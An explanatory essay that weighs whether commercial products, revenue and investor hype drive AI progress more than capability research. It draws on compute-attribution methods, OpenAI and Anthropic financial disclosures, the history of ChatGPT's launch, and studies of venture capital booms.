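# Do products and investor hype speed up AI more than capability research does?

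## The claim and the quantities it compares

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced quickly since the early 2010s, and people who study it disagree about what sets the pace. One view gives most of the credit to capability research, which is published or unpublished work that makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computation. The opposing view holds that products, their revenue and the investors they attract account for more of the acceleration than research and its publication do. People who hold this view usually cite ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. They point out that competitors and investors committed money after the launch, although papers describing the underlying technology had been public for years.

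The claim involves two commercial forces. Commercial deployment means making a model available to outside users or customers, through an app or a programming interface that lets other companies' software call the model. Subscription revenue from deployment pays for current spending on chips. Hype-driven investment is spending based on expected rather than present revenue, prompted by attention to a product, a demonstration or a rival, so a competitor afraid of falling behind may spend billions before selling anything.

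"Acceleration" can also mean either a faster rate of AI progress or an earlier date for a given capability. For example, a launch that makes every laboratory hurry for six months may bring one milestone forward by a few weeks without changing the later rate of progress.

Research and products are also hard to separate. ChatGPT was useful partly because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Researchers had developed RLHF years before the launch. Anyone who credits the launch with the investment that followed still has to decide how much of that credit belongs to RLHF.

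### An early statement of the claim

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, gave an early explicit version of the commercial view in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He was defending the practice of telling the public what existing language models can and cannot do, which worried some of his colleagues. This included information about how the models perform as agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps. Such information could speed up AI by leading people who had underestimated the models to invest more, or by helping researchers understand the models' limits and do better work. Christiano judged that "most of the acceleration effect is flowing through increased interest and investment". He reasoned that recent progress had come mainly from larger scale and general gains in efficiency,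 neither of which had depended much on researchers knowing in detail what the models could do.

Christiano's claim is narrower than the general claim about products and research. He was comparing two effects of one kind of disclosure, which he thought worthwhile despite both effects. He names efficiency gains as a driver of progress, and those gains result from capability research. A reader could accept his judgement and still think that research drives a great deal of progress.

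Christiano also warned against giving any single factor too much credit. Progress depends on the supply of researchers and engineers, the time it takes to train them, advances in hardware, funding from large companies and start-up investors, demonstrated commercial demand and the quality of research ideas. He wrote that when people express extreme concern about one new idea or one popular product, the causes they name often seem to explain far more than 100 per cent of the variation in the pace of AI.

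### Three readings

"Products speed up AI more than research does" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be useless for another.

On the growth-rate reading, AI progresses faster than it used to because of products. Evidence for this would be training budgets, chip purchases or test scores that rose more steeply after the products launched than before. Equally steep growth before and after the launch would count heavily against it. Steeper growth would not be enough by itself, since a research advance could have produced both the product and the faster growth.

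On the no-stall reading, products and investor hype sustained growth that would otherwise have stopped. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010 and attributes most of that growth to higher spending. A research budget cannot support such increases for long. If a laboratory spends $1 million on training and triples the sum every year, it is spending about $6.6 billion after eight years, and by then somebody has to expect customers. If revenue kept the trend going, the record will show growth continuing at a steady rate, so the growth record alone can neither confirm this reading nor refute it. The relevant evidence is who paid, what they would have paid if they had not expected sales, and whether laboratories with few customers kept up.

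Comparing companies' revenue with spending requires some care. Companies often announce a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. When sales are climbing, the run rate can far exceed revenue over the past twelve months. The spending is largely capital expenditure (capex), which is money spent on lasting assets, here mainly chips and data centres.

On the marginal reading, one more product brings a given capability forward by more than one more paper does. This can be false even if the no-stall reading is true. A laboratory may depend on sales to pay for all its chips, while the tenth chatbot on the market attracts hardly any money beyond what the other nine would have attracted without it. Likewise, research as a whole may be indispensable even though a particular paper appeared only a few weeks before a rival's. The relevant quantity is the counterfactual effect of a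 single product or paper, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Estimating this effect requires judging how soon somebody else would have released something similar.

One also has to follow the effect past its first year. Christiano compared neglected areas of AI to "dry tinder". When investment or understanding lags behind what is possible, room for fast progress builds up, which researchers call an overhang. An event that draws money into such an area early uses up easy gains that developers would otherwise have found later, so progress then slows. The payback is the part of the early speed-up that is lost in this slowdown. Christiano expected some payback from most AI investment made in 2023, though he was not confident in his numerical guesses. If the payback is large, a product launch can speed up progress for a year but barely change when a more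 distant capability arrives.

### What goes into an AI system

A language model is a program with up to trillions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it by running text through it and changing those numbers until its predictions improve, which can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. Compute is the computation developers use to train, test and run AI models, or the stock of chips that supplies it. With more compute, developers can train a larger model on more text, which improves performance in a fairly regular way that researchers describe with "scaling laws".

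Developers can also get more from the chips they have by improving algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute they need to reach a fixed level of performance. Better model designs, training procedures and data all raise it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" instead, because much of the apparent improvement in algorithms may come from cleaner or more carefully chosen training text.

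Researchers combine the two quantities in one formula:

**effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency**

Effective compute is the amount of computation a developer would need, using older methods, to match a newer model. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach some level of performance, using it on the same chips doubles effective compute.

Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add, so growth can be divided between them by counting doublings. In an invented industry where physical compute grows fourfold each year and efficiency doubles, effective compute grows eightfold. That is three doublings, two from physical compute and one from efficiency, so physical compute accounts for two thirds of the growth and efficiency for one third.

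The real figures are close to the invented ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) attributed slightly under two thirds of the growth in effective compute between 2014 and 2023 to physical compute. The share depends on what is measured. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured how much faster people finished consulting, data-analysis and management tasks with newer models, and compute accounts for about 56 per cent of the time saved. The other 44 per cent is a residual that includes users learning to work with the models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) credited compute with 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, measured by the top scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

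### Why a share of growth is not a share of causation

Even if everyone agreed on the measurements, a two-thirds share for compute would not imply a two-thirds share for money, so it would not show that the commercial view is right.

The philosopher Elliott Sober (2010) begins *Apportioning causal responsibility* by asking whether a particle's acceleration owes more to gravity or to electricity. Dividing up the causes makes sense here because mass produces one force and charge the other, so physicists can calculate each force separately and add them. The inputs to AI combine by multiplication rather than addition, and each also helps produce the other.

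Multiplication alone makes each factor's share of growth depend on the order in which the factors are counted. In the invented industry, effective compute rises in a year from 1 unit to 8, because extra chips multiply it by 4 and better methods multiply it by 2. If the chips are counted first, they add 3 units and the methods add 4. If the methods are counted first, they add only 1 unit and the chips add 6. The industry's records give no reason to prefer either order.

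| Way of dividing the gain | Compute | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings (logarithms) | 67% | 33% |
| Units, chips first | 43% | 57% |
| Units, methods first | 86% | 14% |
| Units, average of both orders | 64% | 36% |
| Units lost if that factor had not grown | 86% | 57% |

The percentages in the last row add up to 143, which is the overcounting Christiano complained of. This happens even when neither figure is exaggerated. Each is a correct answer to a counterfactual question, but it is a mistake to treat the two as shares of one total.

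Averaging over the possible orders is a standard remedy, known as the Shapley value after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. Ho and colleagues used it because their statistical model was nonlinear and they could not attribute the gains more simply. They attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the performance gains to compute. They also noted that better algorithms and larger training runs historically arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate in the data, whatever averaging rule is used.

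Efficiency gains do not multiply neatly with one another. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested a set of well-known improvements separately and then in combination. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold saving in compute, but the combination delivered 7.9-fold. Some gains also depended on scale. The advantage of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, over an older design called the LSTM grew from about sixfold at a small training budget to 26-fold at a budget thirty times larger, according to Epoch AI's summary of the results. These experiments used very small models, so the size of the effect at commercial scale is uncertain. But if the pattern holds, a company that merely buys more chips will show a rise in measured efficiency without having discovered anything, and the effect of its spending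 will be credited to research. It is just as easy to credit spending with the effect of research, because the transformer made large chip purchases more worthwhile, and those purchases are counted under compute.

Spending and research progress also drive each other over time. A University of Chicago team, writing in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate, so whoever paid for the chips also paid for part of the discovery. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* argues that better methods also attract money, because a bigger training run becomes a more attractive investment when a run of any given size is expected to produce a better model than before. Its main evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold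 while efficiency was improving rapidly. This shows that efficiency gains did not stop spending from growing, but not how much of the growth they caused. The essay also says that further growth depends on products selling well enough to justify the investment.

Feedback of this kind can reverse the accounting shares. Suppose investors in the invented industry pay for larger training runs partly because the methods keep improving. If research stopped, efficiency would stop improving and compute would only double each year, so effective compute would grow twofold instead of eightfold. Two of the three yearly doublings would be lost, although research accounts for only one of them in the formula.

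If research continued without sales, compute would again only double, and researchers with fewer chips for their experiments would improve efficiency by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. Effective compute would grow about 2.8-fold, or one and a half doublings instead of three, so half of the growth depended on sales, even though the formula has no term for them. An industry in which neither dependence existed could report the same fourfold growth in compute and twofold growth in efficiency every year. Distinguishing the two industries requires evidence about what investors and researchers would have done in other circumstances.

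### Research done and research published

The claim usually compares products with "capability research and its publication", as if research and publication had a single effect. But a laboratory that finds a better training method can use it the same week and never publish it. Publication affects only other developers, and the size of that effect depends on what they do with the method and how much later they would have found it themselves. Someone deciding whether to release a paper controls only this effect on other developers.

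Mertens and colleagues came close to measuring the two separately. They fitted the test scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to four components: training compute, the period of release, the developer, and a remainder specific to each model. The period term captures efficiency gains that all developers shared. The developer term captures a company's lasting advantage at equal compute, which the paper's title calls "secret sauce". Depending on which models they included, the developer term explained 14 to 34 per cent of the differences in scores, and the period term explained 3 to 10 per cent.

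Those percentages describe differences between models, so they do not show that secret research is several times as important as open research. An advance that every developer adopts in the same period can improve all of that period's models without creating any difference between them. The shared term also covers more than publication, because know-how spreads through employees who change jobs and through products, when competitors study or train on released models.

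## How sales become computing power

Sales speed up AI progress mainly by paying for compute. When a product gains paying users, investors and lenders advance more money because they expect further sales. The company then signs contracts with cloud providers and chip makers, and when the chips arrive, it divides them among customers, experiments and training runs. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, calls this a "flywheel" because the new compute produces better models, which bring in more users. Some steps take weeks and others more than a year, so the customers who use a chip are often not the people who paid for it.

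### How long each step takes

Sales change quickly after a company releases a new model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised its run rate from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Demand was strongest for programming and agents. OpenAI's sales also jumped after it released GPT-6 in September 2026. Customers liked its successor, GPT-6.2, much less, and OpenAI's run rate then stayed flat for two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026).

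The same report has data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many companies' models. OpenAI's share of the business spending there on OpenAI and Anthropic models was about 20 per cent in January, nearly 60 per cent in the weeks after GPT-6 and about 35 per cent by the end of November. Large firms probably switch more slowly than developers on OpenRouter, who can change models easily. Even so, much of a laboratory's revenue depends on whether its latest research produced a better model than its rival's.

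Compute takes much longer. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), and Friar writes that OpenAI makes its commitments "years in advance". Installation is only a small part of the wait. In May 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave reported that it took about three months to start earning money from hardware after receiving it, and it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year.

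A company in a hurry can rent chips that are already running. This short-term capacity is available within months, but it costs more. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, a finished data centre in Memphis, from its rival xAI. It also rented part of Colossus 2, and the two together cost up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip that analysts use as a common unit.

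AI companies usually order computing capacity well before they use it, so customers rarely pay for the chips that serve them. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. If it followed its normal practice, it ordered most of that capacity between July 2024 and June 2025. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was $1.16 billion. Suppliers accepted the orders because investors backed the company and expected future sales.

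### OpenAI

OpenAI has published its data-centre power and revenue run rate for three year-ends. No auditor has checked these figures. Epoch AI converted the power into H100 equivalents, using Nvidia's chip specifications and assumptions about which chips OpenAI used.

| End of year | Data-centre power | Estimated H100 equivalents | Run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 100,000 | $2 billion |
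| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 400,000 | $6 billion |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.7 million | over $20 billion |

Friar concludes that revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that more compute would have brought faster growth. In her account compute produces sales, which is nearly the reverse of the commercial view. Her three pairs of figures, in which compute and revenue both roughly triple each year, cannot show which one drives the other. They would look the same if sales paid for the chips, if a shortage of chips limited sales, or if investors paid for both. Friar also had reason to favour her reading, because OpenAI was raising money to buy compute.

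The run rate overstates what customers paid. OpenAI booked $13.07 billion of revenue in 2025, so customers covered about 38 per cent of its $34 billion in costs. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. The revenue and cost totals come from unpublished audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

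Figures for 2026 are less certain. In late September, press reports put OpenAI's run rate at $70 billion. The correct figure was about $50 billion, and the reports attributed the difference to partners' gross revenue. In a November interview, Friar confirmed that the run rate had been close to $50 billion at the end of September. Unnamed sources again put it at about $50 billion at the end of November, and one of them said this was nearly 20 per cent below the company's own outlook. OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion for the whole year.

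OpenAI's spending is well above that. Greg Brockman, its president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company will spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year and another $40 billion in 2027, citing people familiar with its finances who were quoted by The Information. If cash receipts are close to revenue, OpenAI is spending about $80 billion this year and customers are covering a little under half of it.

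The company's longer-term plans are even larger, and they change quickly. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute, and a presentation in July raised the figure to $856 billion, as Stan reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). By December, the Wall Street Journal put the figure at about $750 billion through the end of the decade. These are planned amounts, and they may not cover the same contracts. Outside forecasters quoted by Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts of power each by the end of 2026.

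### Anthropic

Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence on how sales turn into compute. The company filed a prospectus in October 2026 for a planned public offering and has since amended it. Quarterly results in a prospectus are normally unaudited, but the company is legally liable for errors in them. Anthropic's results confirm an earlier press report that its compute spending would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second.

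| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute spending | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.71 |

Anthropic reported the $2.08, and the compute figures for the first two quarters are calculated from it and the half-year total. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives the company's explanation that it had bought its capacity long before, so compute spending did not move with demand in the same quarter, and each dollar of that spending brought in more as customers arrived. In early 2025, each dollar had brought in only $0.40.

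Anthropic then ran short of compute. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, about half of its compute spending for the period. This capacity was much more expensive and was the main reason the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). In this case, sales turned into compute within about two quarters. But the purchase probably added little to the world's stock of chips, because capacity available at such short notice mostly exists already and could have been rented by someone else.

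Long-term contracts lead suppliers to build more, and Anthropic signed them quickly once its sales took off. Its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June 2026. By November, equipment leases and later contracts had brought the total to $900.9 billion, about half of it due before the end of 2030, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Much of this capacity will arrive in 2027 or later, so most of the effect of 2026 sales on AI capabilities, whatever its size, has not happened yet.

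Anthropic disclosed a revenue run rate of $71 billion for the end of September and $81 billion for the end of October, its latest figure. One unnamed person quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) put it at more than $65 billion for the end of July, which the later disclosures make plausible.

The filing also roughly shows who paid for research. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had about 2 per cent of its revenue, or roughly $20 million, left after the cost of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. Training, research and internal use of Claude took at least $1.2 billion of compute, so investors paid for practically all of it. A year later, the company had 66 per cent left, or about $10.8 billion, and the same uses took at least $5.9 billion. Customers could by then pay for all of that compute, although salaries and other costs still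 left a small operating loss for the half-year.

Investors have meanwhile supplied far more money than Anthropic has used. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand. So far, this money may have served mainly to reassure suppliers that are signing contracts of up to ten years. About $70.7 billion of the commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, which is most of the current run rate. Kahn points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that customers can leave at any time, so the company would still owe these payments if demand fell.

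### Who pays for the rest

OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised revenue of about $131 billion. According to Epoch AI, world capital spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, led by a few large technology companies. The two laboratories' sales equal about 13 per cent of that spending. The $131 billion is a rough total. Anthropic includes the full price of Claude sales made through cloud companies and counts the fees it pays them as an expense, while OpenAI's $50 billion seems to leave out part of what its partners collect.

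Chips and buildings last for several years, so one year's revenue does not have to match one year's capex. If they lasted five years on average, $1 trillion of capex would have to earn about $200 billion a year before electricity, staff or profit. The laboratories' combined sales are below even that, and they spend only part of their revenue on compute, so someone else has to cover the difference for now.

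The largest share of the money for computing power comes from the profits of older businesses. Google and Meta earn theirs mostly from advertising, while Amazon and Microsoft have large cloud businesses that rent computers to other companies. According to Epoch AI, capital spending now takes most of the operating profit of the companies leading the build-out. Unlike a start-up, these companies can keep spending through a bad year for chatbots, but they have little operating profit left to fund an increase.

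AI companies also raise money from shareholders. In November 2026, Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion. OpenAI was finding it harder to raise money. It had cut a planned funding round by $10 billion and lowered the valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, but was still struggling to complete the round in early December.

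Anthropic has borrowed only $6.2 billion directly, but much of its compute comes on terms that work like borrowing. It has agreed to pay the chip company Broadcom about $161 billion in rent over five-year leases, and it may also issue Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes. Under a lease, the equipment's owner pays for it upfront, and Anthropic repays the owner from later sales.

Some suppliers also fund their own customers. AMD, Broadcom, Google and others together expect to invest $26 billion in Anthropic. Amazon and Google both own shares in the company, sell it compute, resell its models and compete with it (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). If a supplier buys $5 billion of a laboratory's shares, for example, and the laboratory spends the money on the supplier's chips, the supplier reports $5 billion of sales even though no user of the laboratory's products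 has paid anything. The investment amounts to early credit if users arrive later, but if they do not, the supplier loses the value of its shares and a large buyer at the same time.

A successful product can therefore lead to much more spending than it earns in revenue. Anthropic has promised about $11 of future spending for every dollar of its current annualised revenue. This supports the view that products and investor hype matter more than research, since a paper on a new training method gives suppliers no comparable reason to sign a ten-year contract. But much of the money depends on what investors expect rather than what customers have paid, so a disappointing model can reduce it quickly.

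### The laboratories' share of world compute

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. It describes these estimates as more tentative than its usual work.

The estimate starts from AI chip sales, which had reached the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if chips start work three months after sale, or about 12 million if they take six months. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million, or 20 to 30 per cent of the total. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, but perhaps only half of theirs goes to their frontier laboratories, which adds roughly 15 per cent. Google rents much of the rest to cloud customers,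 and Meta uses a large part of its own to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

A rise in capital spending is only partly a response to chatbots and coding agents. Smaller developers, image and video generators, and biology and recommendation systems also use AI chips, and some were earning money before ChatGPT came out. Many also benefit from language model research because they use the same transformer design.

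The low share also lets the leading laboratories grow by taking chips from others. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year up to 2025, while the world's stock grew about threefold in 2025. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, the world gained no chips, because existing ones moved from xAI, which had few customers, to Anthropic, which had more than it had the chips to serve. That may still have sped up progress, if Anthropic's researchers make better use of the chips than xAI's would have. But a new data centre of the same size would have had a larger effect, and Anthropic's accounts don't show whether the chips it uses are new or taken over from another developer.

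### Competition between customers and research

Once the chips are running, customers compete with researchers for them. The best available figures on how a lab divides its compute come from Anthropic's prospectus, supplemented by some estimates from Tom's Hardware.

| Use of Anthropic's compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | 44% | 27% |
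| Free access to Claude, at most | 5% | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 51% | 66% |

The last row combines experiments, the training runs that produce finished models, and internal use, which includes employees running Claude for their own work. Anthropic does not publish how much goes to experiments and how much to those training runs. The percentages are shares of spending, not of chips, and another laboratory may divide its compute quite differently.

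When chips are short, a popular product can slow research. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute and uses 30 for customers and 70 for research. A new product doubles customer demand to 60 units, which leaves 40 for research. The laboratory orders more chips with the new revenue, and fifteen months later it has 250 units. Customers now use 120, which leaves 130 for research. Research had 30 units less than before for fifteen months and now has 60 more, so it takes another seven and a half months to make up the loss. The loss becomes permanent if demand keeps growing faster than deliveries, or if the laboratory would have attracted the same investment without the product.

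Anthropic was short of compute in 2026. Its filing describes "a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Yet the research side of its budget grew about fivefold in a year while the cost of serving customers grew 2.3-fold, so customers seem to have borne most of the shortage, at least until June. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that AI providers, especially Anthropic, tightened usage limits or moved from flat fees to charging by use, and that Anthropic's services often failed. Anthropic also accidentally made its coding agent worse at least three times while trying to free up capacity. The essay predicts that the shortage will slow progress in capabilities somewhat but not stop it.

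These figures are evidence against a simple version of the objection, in which every new customer takes chips away from research. But Anthropic's researchers might have had even more compute if customers had wanted less, and no published figures show how the company divided the expensive capacity it bought in the third quarter between research and customers.

One laboratory's commercial success can also make computing power more expensive for others. The hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30 per cent in the early months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Even the four-year-old H100 became more expensive to rent. At higher prices, a university group or small company with a fixed budget can run fewer experiments.

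Laboratories can ease the competition between customers and research by serving each customer with less compute. Anthropic said that its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, cut the cost of a task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and greater efficiency. The saving may not go to research. Friar argues in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026) that cheaper AI makes more uses worthwhile, so total use rises, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. OpenAI has also developed its own chip, Jalapeño, for running finished models. Running customers' requests on such chips frees general-purpose chips for training, though both kinds still compete for space in the same chip factories and data centres.

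## How attention and rivalry raise spending ahead of sales

Hype-driven investment depends on what investors and managers expect AI systems to do, and a product that anyone can try changes those expectations faster than a research paper that few people read. The expectations may be right, as they were for the investors who funded Anthropic's research before its sales grew rapidly.

When expectations rise, a company can raise more money by selling the same share of itself. A start-up valued at $2 billion gets $200 million for a tenth of its shares. If its valuation rises to $20 billion, the same tenth brings in $2 billion, even if the start-up has gained no customers.

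Fear of a rival can justify spending that never brings in new sales. If a search company earns $60 billion a year and its managers see a 2 per cent chance that chatbots will take half of it, the expected loss is $600 million a year. If a rival's launch raises their estimate to 20 per cent, the expected loss rises to $6 billion a year. The company could then reasonably spend several billion dollars on its own chatbot to protect its existing earnings, even if the chatbot itself earned nothing.

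Rivals also bid for the same researchers. When Meta tried to catch up in 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay and promised their new laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute", according to Epoch AI. Hiring researchers from another laboratory doesn't increase the number in the field. High pay can attract people from other fields, but they need time to train.

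### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be a great success. About three months after the launch, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of its makers for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. They had regarded it as a "research preview" to collect feedback from the public and fix some of the model's flaws. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, said that testers had used earlier versions for a few months and liked them. His team worried most that the model made things up. They released it after limited tests suggested that it was somewhat more factual and safer than the models already available.

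A press report from the same period gave a more competitive reason. According to a summary of the report by the software developer Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly so that other companies would not upstage it. OpenAI could have had both reasons. But if the report is right, OpenAI thought somebody else might soon release something similar, and rivalry was already affecting release decisions before ChatGPT came out.

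Little of the technology in ChatGPT was new. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020 and the improved GPT-3.5 models some months before ChatGPT. In January 2022 it had also released InstructGPT, which it trained with RLHF to follow instructions. It built ChatGPT from the same language model as InstructGPT, using a similar method. The main additions were example conversations and ratings that favoured the habits of a good assistant, such as asking a question when a request is unclear. Schulman said the models' scores on standard tests did not differ much, but his colleague Liam Fedus said the conversational data had "a big positive impact".

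ChatGPT changed access much more than it changed the underlying model. OpenAI had offered its earlier models mainly to software developers, who could connect them to their own programs. ChatGPT was a free web page where anyone could type a question and then correct a misunderstanding in the next message. Jan Leike, who led the OpenAI team working to make models do what users want, pointed out that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. This suggests that the interface and free access explain much of the attention, although Leike said OpenAI did not know why ChatGPT had spread so fast.

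### How investors and rivals reacted

In February 2023, MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* reported a $10 billion deal between OpenAI and Microsoft, which was already building OpenAI's technology into Office and Bing. By March, the magazine's Will Douglas Heaven was describing a "gold rush" of companies and investors into language models.

The number of users is less certain. The popular figure of 100 million in January is an outside estimate based on web traffic. Willison had more confidence in a figure of more than 30 million after two months, which came from two people with knowledge of OpenAI's data. Both figures were far above what OpenAI had expected.

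Microsoft invested in OpenAI well ahead of sales. *Beyond the AI Hype*, from the Centre for Future Generations, reports that OpenAI projected revenue of $1.6 billion for 2023, about $700 million of it from ChatGPT. The deal was worth about six times that total. But ChatGPT may not have prompted all of the investment. Microsoft's Bing Chat ran on what OpenAI described as a next-generation model, so Microsoft had probably seen stronger systems than the public had.

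The best-known story about Google's response to ChatGPT comes from later retellings. In an article for ChatGPT's third anniversary, Quartz (2025) wrote that the launch forced Google to declare a "code red", an internal emergency, and to rush out its own chatbot, Bard. Google did release Bard, but the phrase "code red" doesn't show how much the company spent or whether it moved researchers from other AI projects. Quartz also wrote that OpenAI started the race "accidentally", which is hard to reconcile with the earlier report that OpenAI was trying to get ahead of its competitors.

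Chip sales are better evidence of extra spending. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's AI sales grew more than fourfold in 2023 and then by about 70 per cent a year. Language model companies had little revenue in 2023, so their customers cannot have paid for most of those chips. However, the sales figure is in dollars, so higher prices could account for part of the jump, and it includes chips bought for other kinds of AI.

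### The gap between perception and ability

According to Christiano, people reacted so strongly to ChatGPT because they had underestimated what language models could already do. Most had not noticed the progress since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was, until a free chatbot made it obvious. He thought they would have noticed eventually anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT.

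If Christiano is right, most of the investment that followed ChatGPT's launch was coming anyway, and the launch only brought it forward. He therefore objected to crediting the launch with a fixed sum, such as $10 billion. He thought it more reasonable to ask how much investment moved forward, and by how long.

A weakness of his account is that the GPT-3.5 models had been available to developers for months without closing the gap, so better models were not enough by themselves. GPT-4 could have gone equally unnoticed if OpenAI had offered it only to developers. Somebody had to put a good model into a form the public would use. OpenAI's reported fear of being upstaged suggests that another company might have done so, but Fedus thought the odds were against ChatGPT because so many earlier attempts at a general-purpose chatbot had disappointed people.

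Christiano's critics also doubted that any company could have released a successful chatbot without RLHF. Christiano believed that training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. One critic cited the early version of Bing Chat, which behaved aggressively towards users and which outside observers guessed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. This is weak evidence against Christiano, because nobody outside the companies knew how Microsoft had trained Bing Chat, and poor training data could also explain its behaviour. If the critic is right, though, much of the credit for closing the gap belongs to the researchers who developed RLHF.

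The explanation also implies that later products will usually have a smaller effect. Once investors know roughly what the models can do, they learn little from another good chatbot. A disappointing product can even lower expectations. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chance of having the best AI model fell from 75 to 14 per cent on prediction markets within an hour, according to Quartz. But this only shifted confidence from OpenAI to other companies, and total spending on AI kept rising.

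### What earlier booms did for innovation

Economists have studied whether investment booms produce useful inventions or mostly waste. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) examined the common belief that venture capitalists, who invest in young companies, fund worse companies when money is plentiful. They followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2004 through the end of 2010. Companies funded in booms would fail more often whether they were worse or just riskier, but the successful ones would be worth less if the companies were worse and more if they were riskier.

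Start-ups first funded in busy periods were riskier. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf measured how active the market was by counting the start-ups that received their first funding in each quarter. The chance of bankruptcy was 20 per cent for companies first funded in a quiet quarter (the 25th percentile) and 35 per cent for those first funded in a busy one (the 75th). But companies from the busy quarter that reached the stock market were worth about $54 million more when they listed. The median value for all listings in the sample was $151 million. Successful companies from busy quarters also had more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often.

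This pattern could arise simply because risky new technologies attract money when they appear. To rule this out, the study used the amount of money buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds purchase established, profitable companies, so their fundraising should have little to do with new inventions. But pension funds and university endowments tend to increase their investments in buyout and venture capital funds together. When venture capital became more plentiful for this reason, it still went to riskier start-ups, and the estimated effect was larger than in the simple comparison. The method assumes that buyout fundraising is unrelated to how risky new start-ups would be two years later, which is plausible but impossible to prove.

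The study supports the idea that extra money changes what gets built, even when better opportunities did not attract that money. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that in hot markets "everything that would have been funded before gets funded", along with more radical projects.

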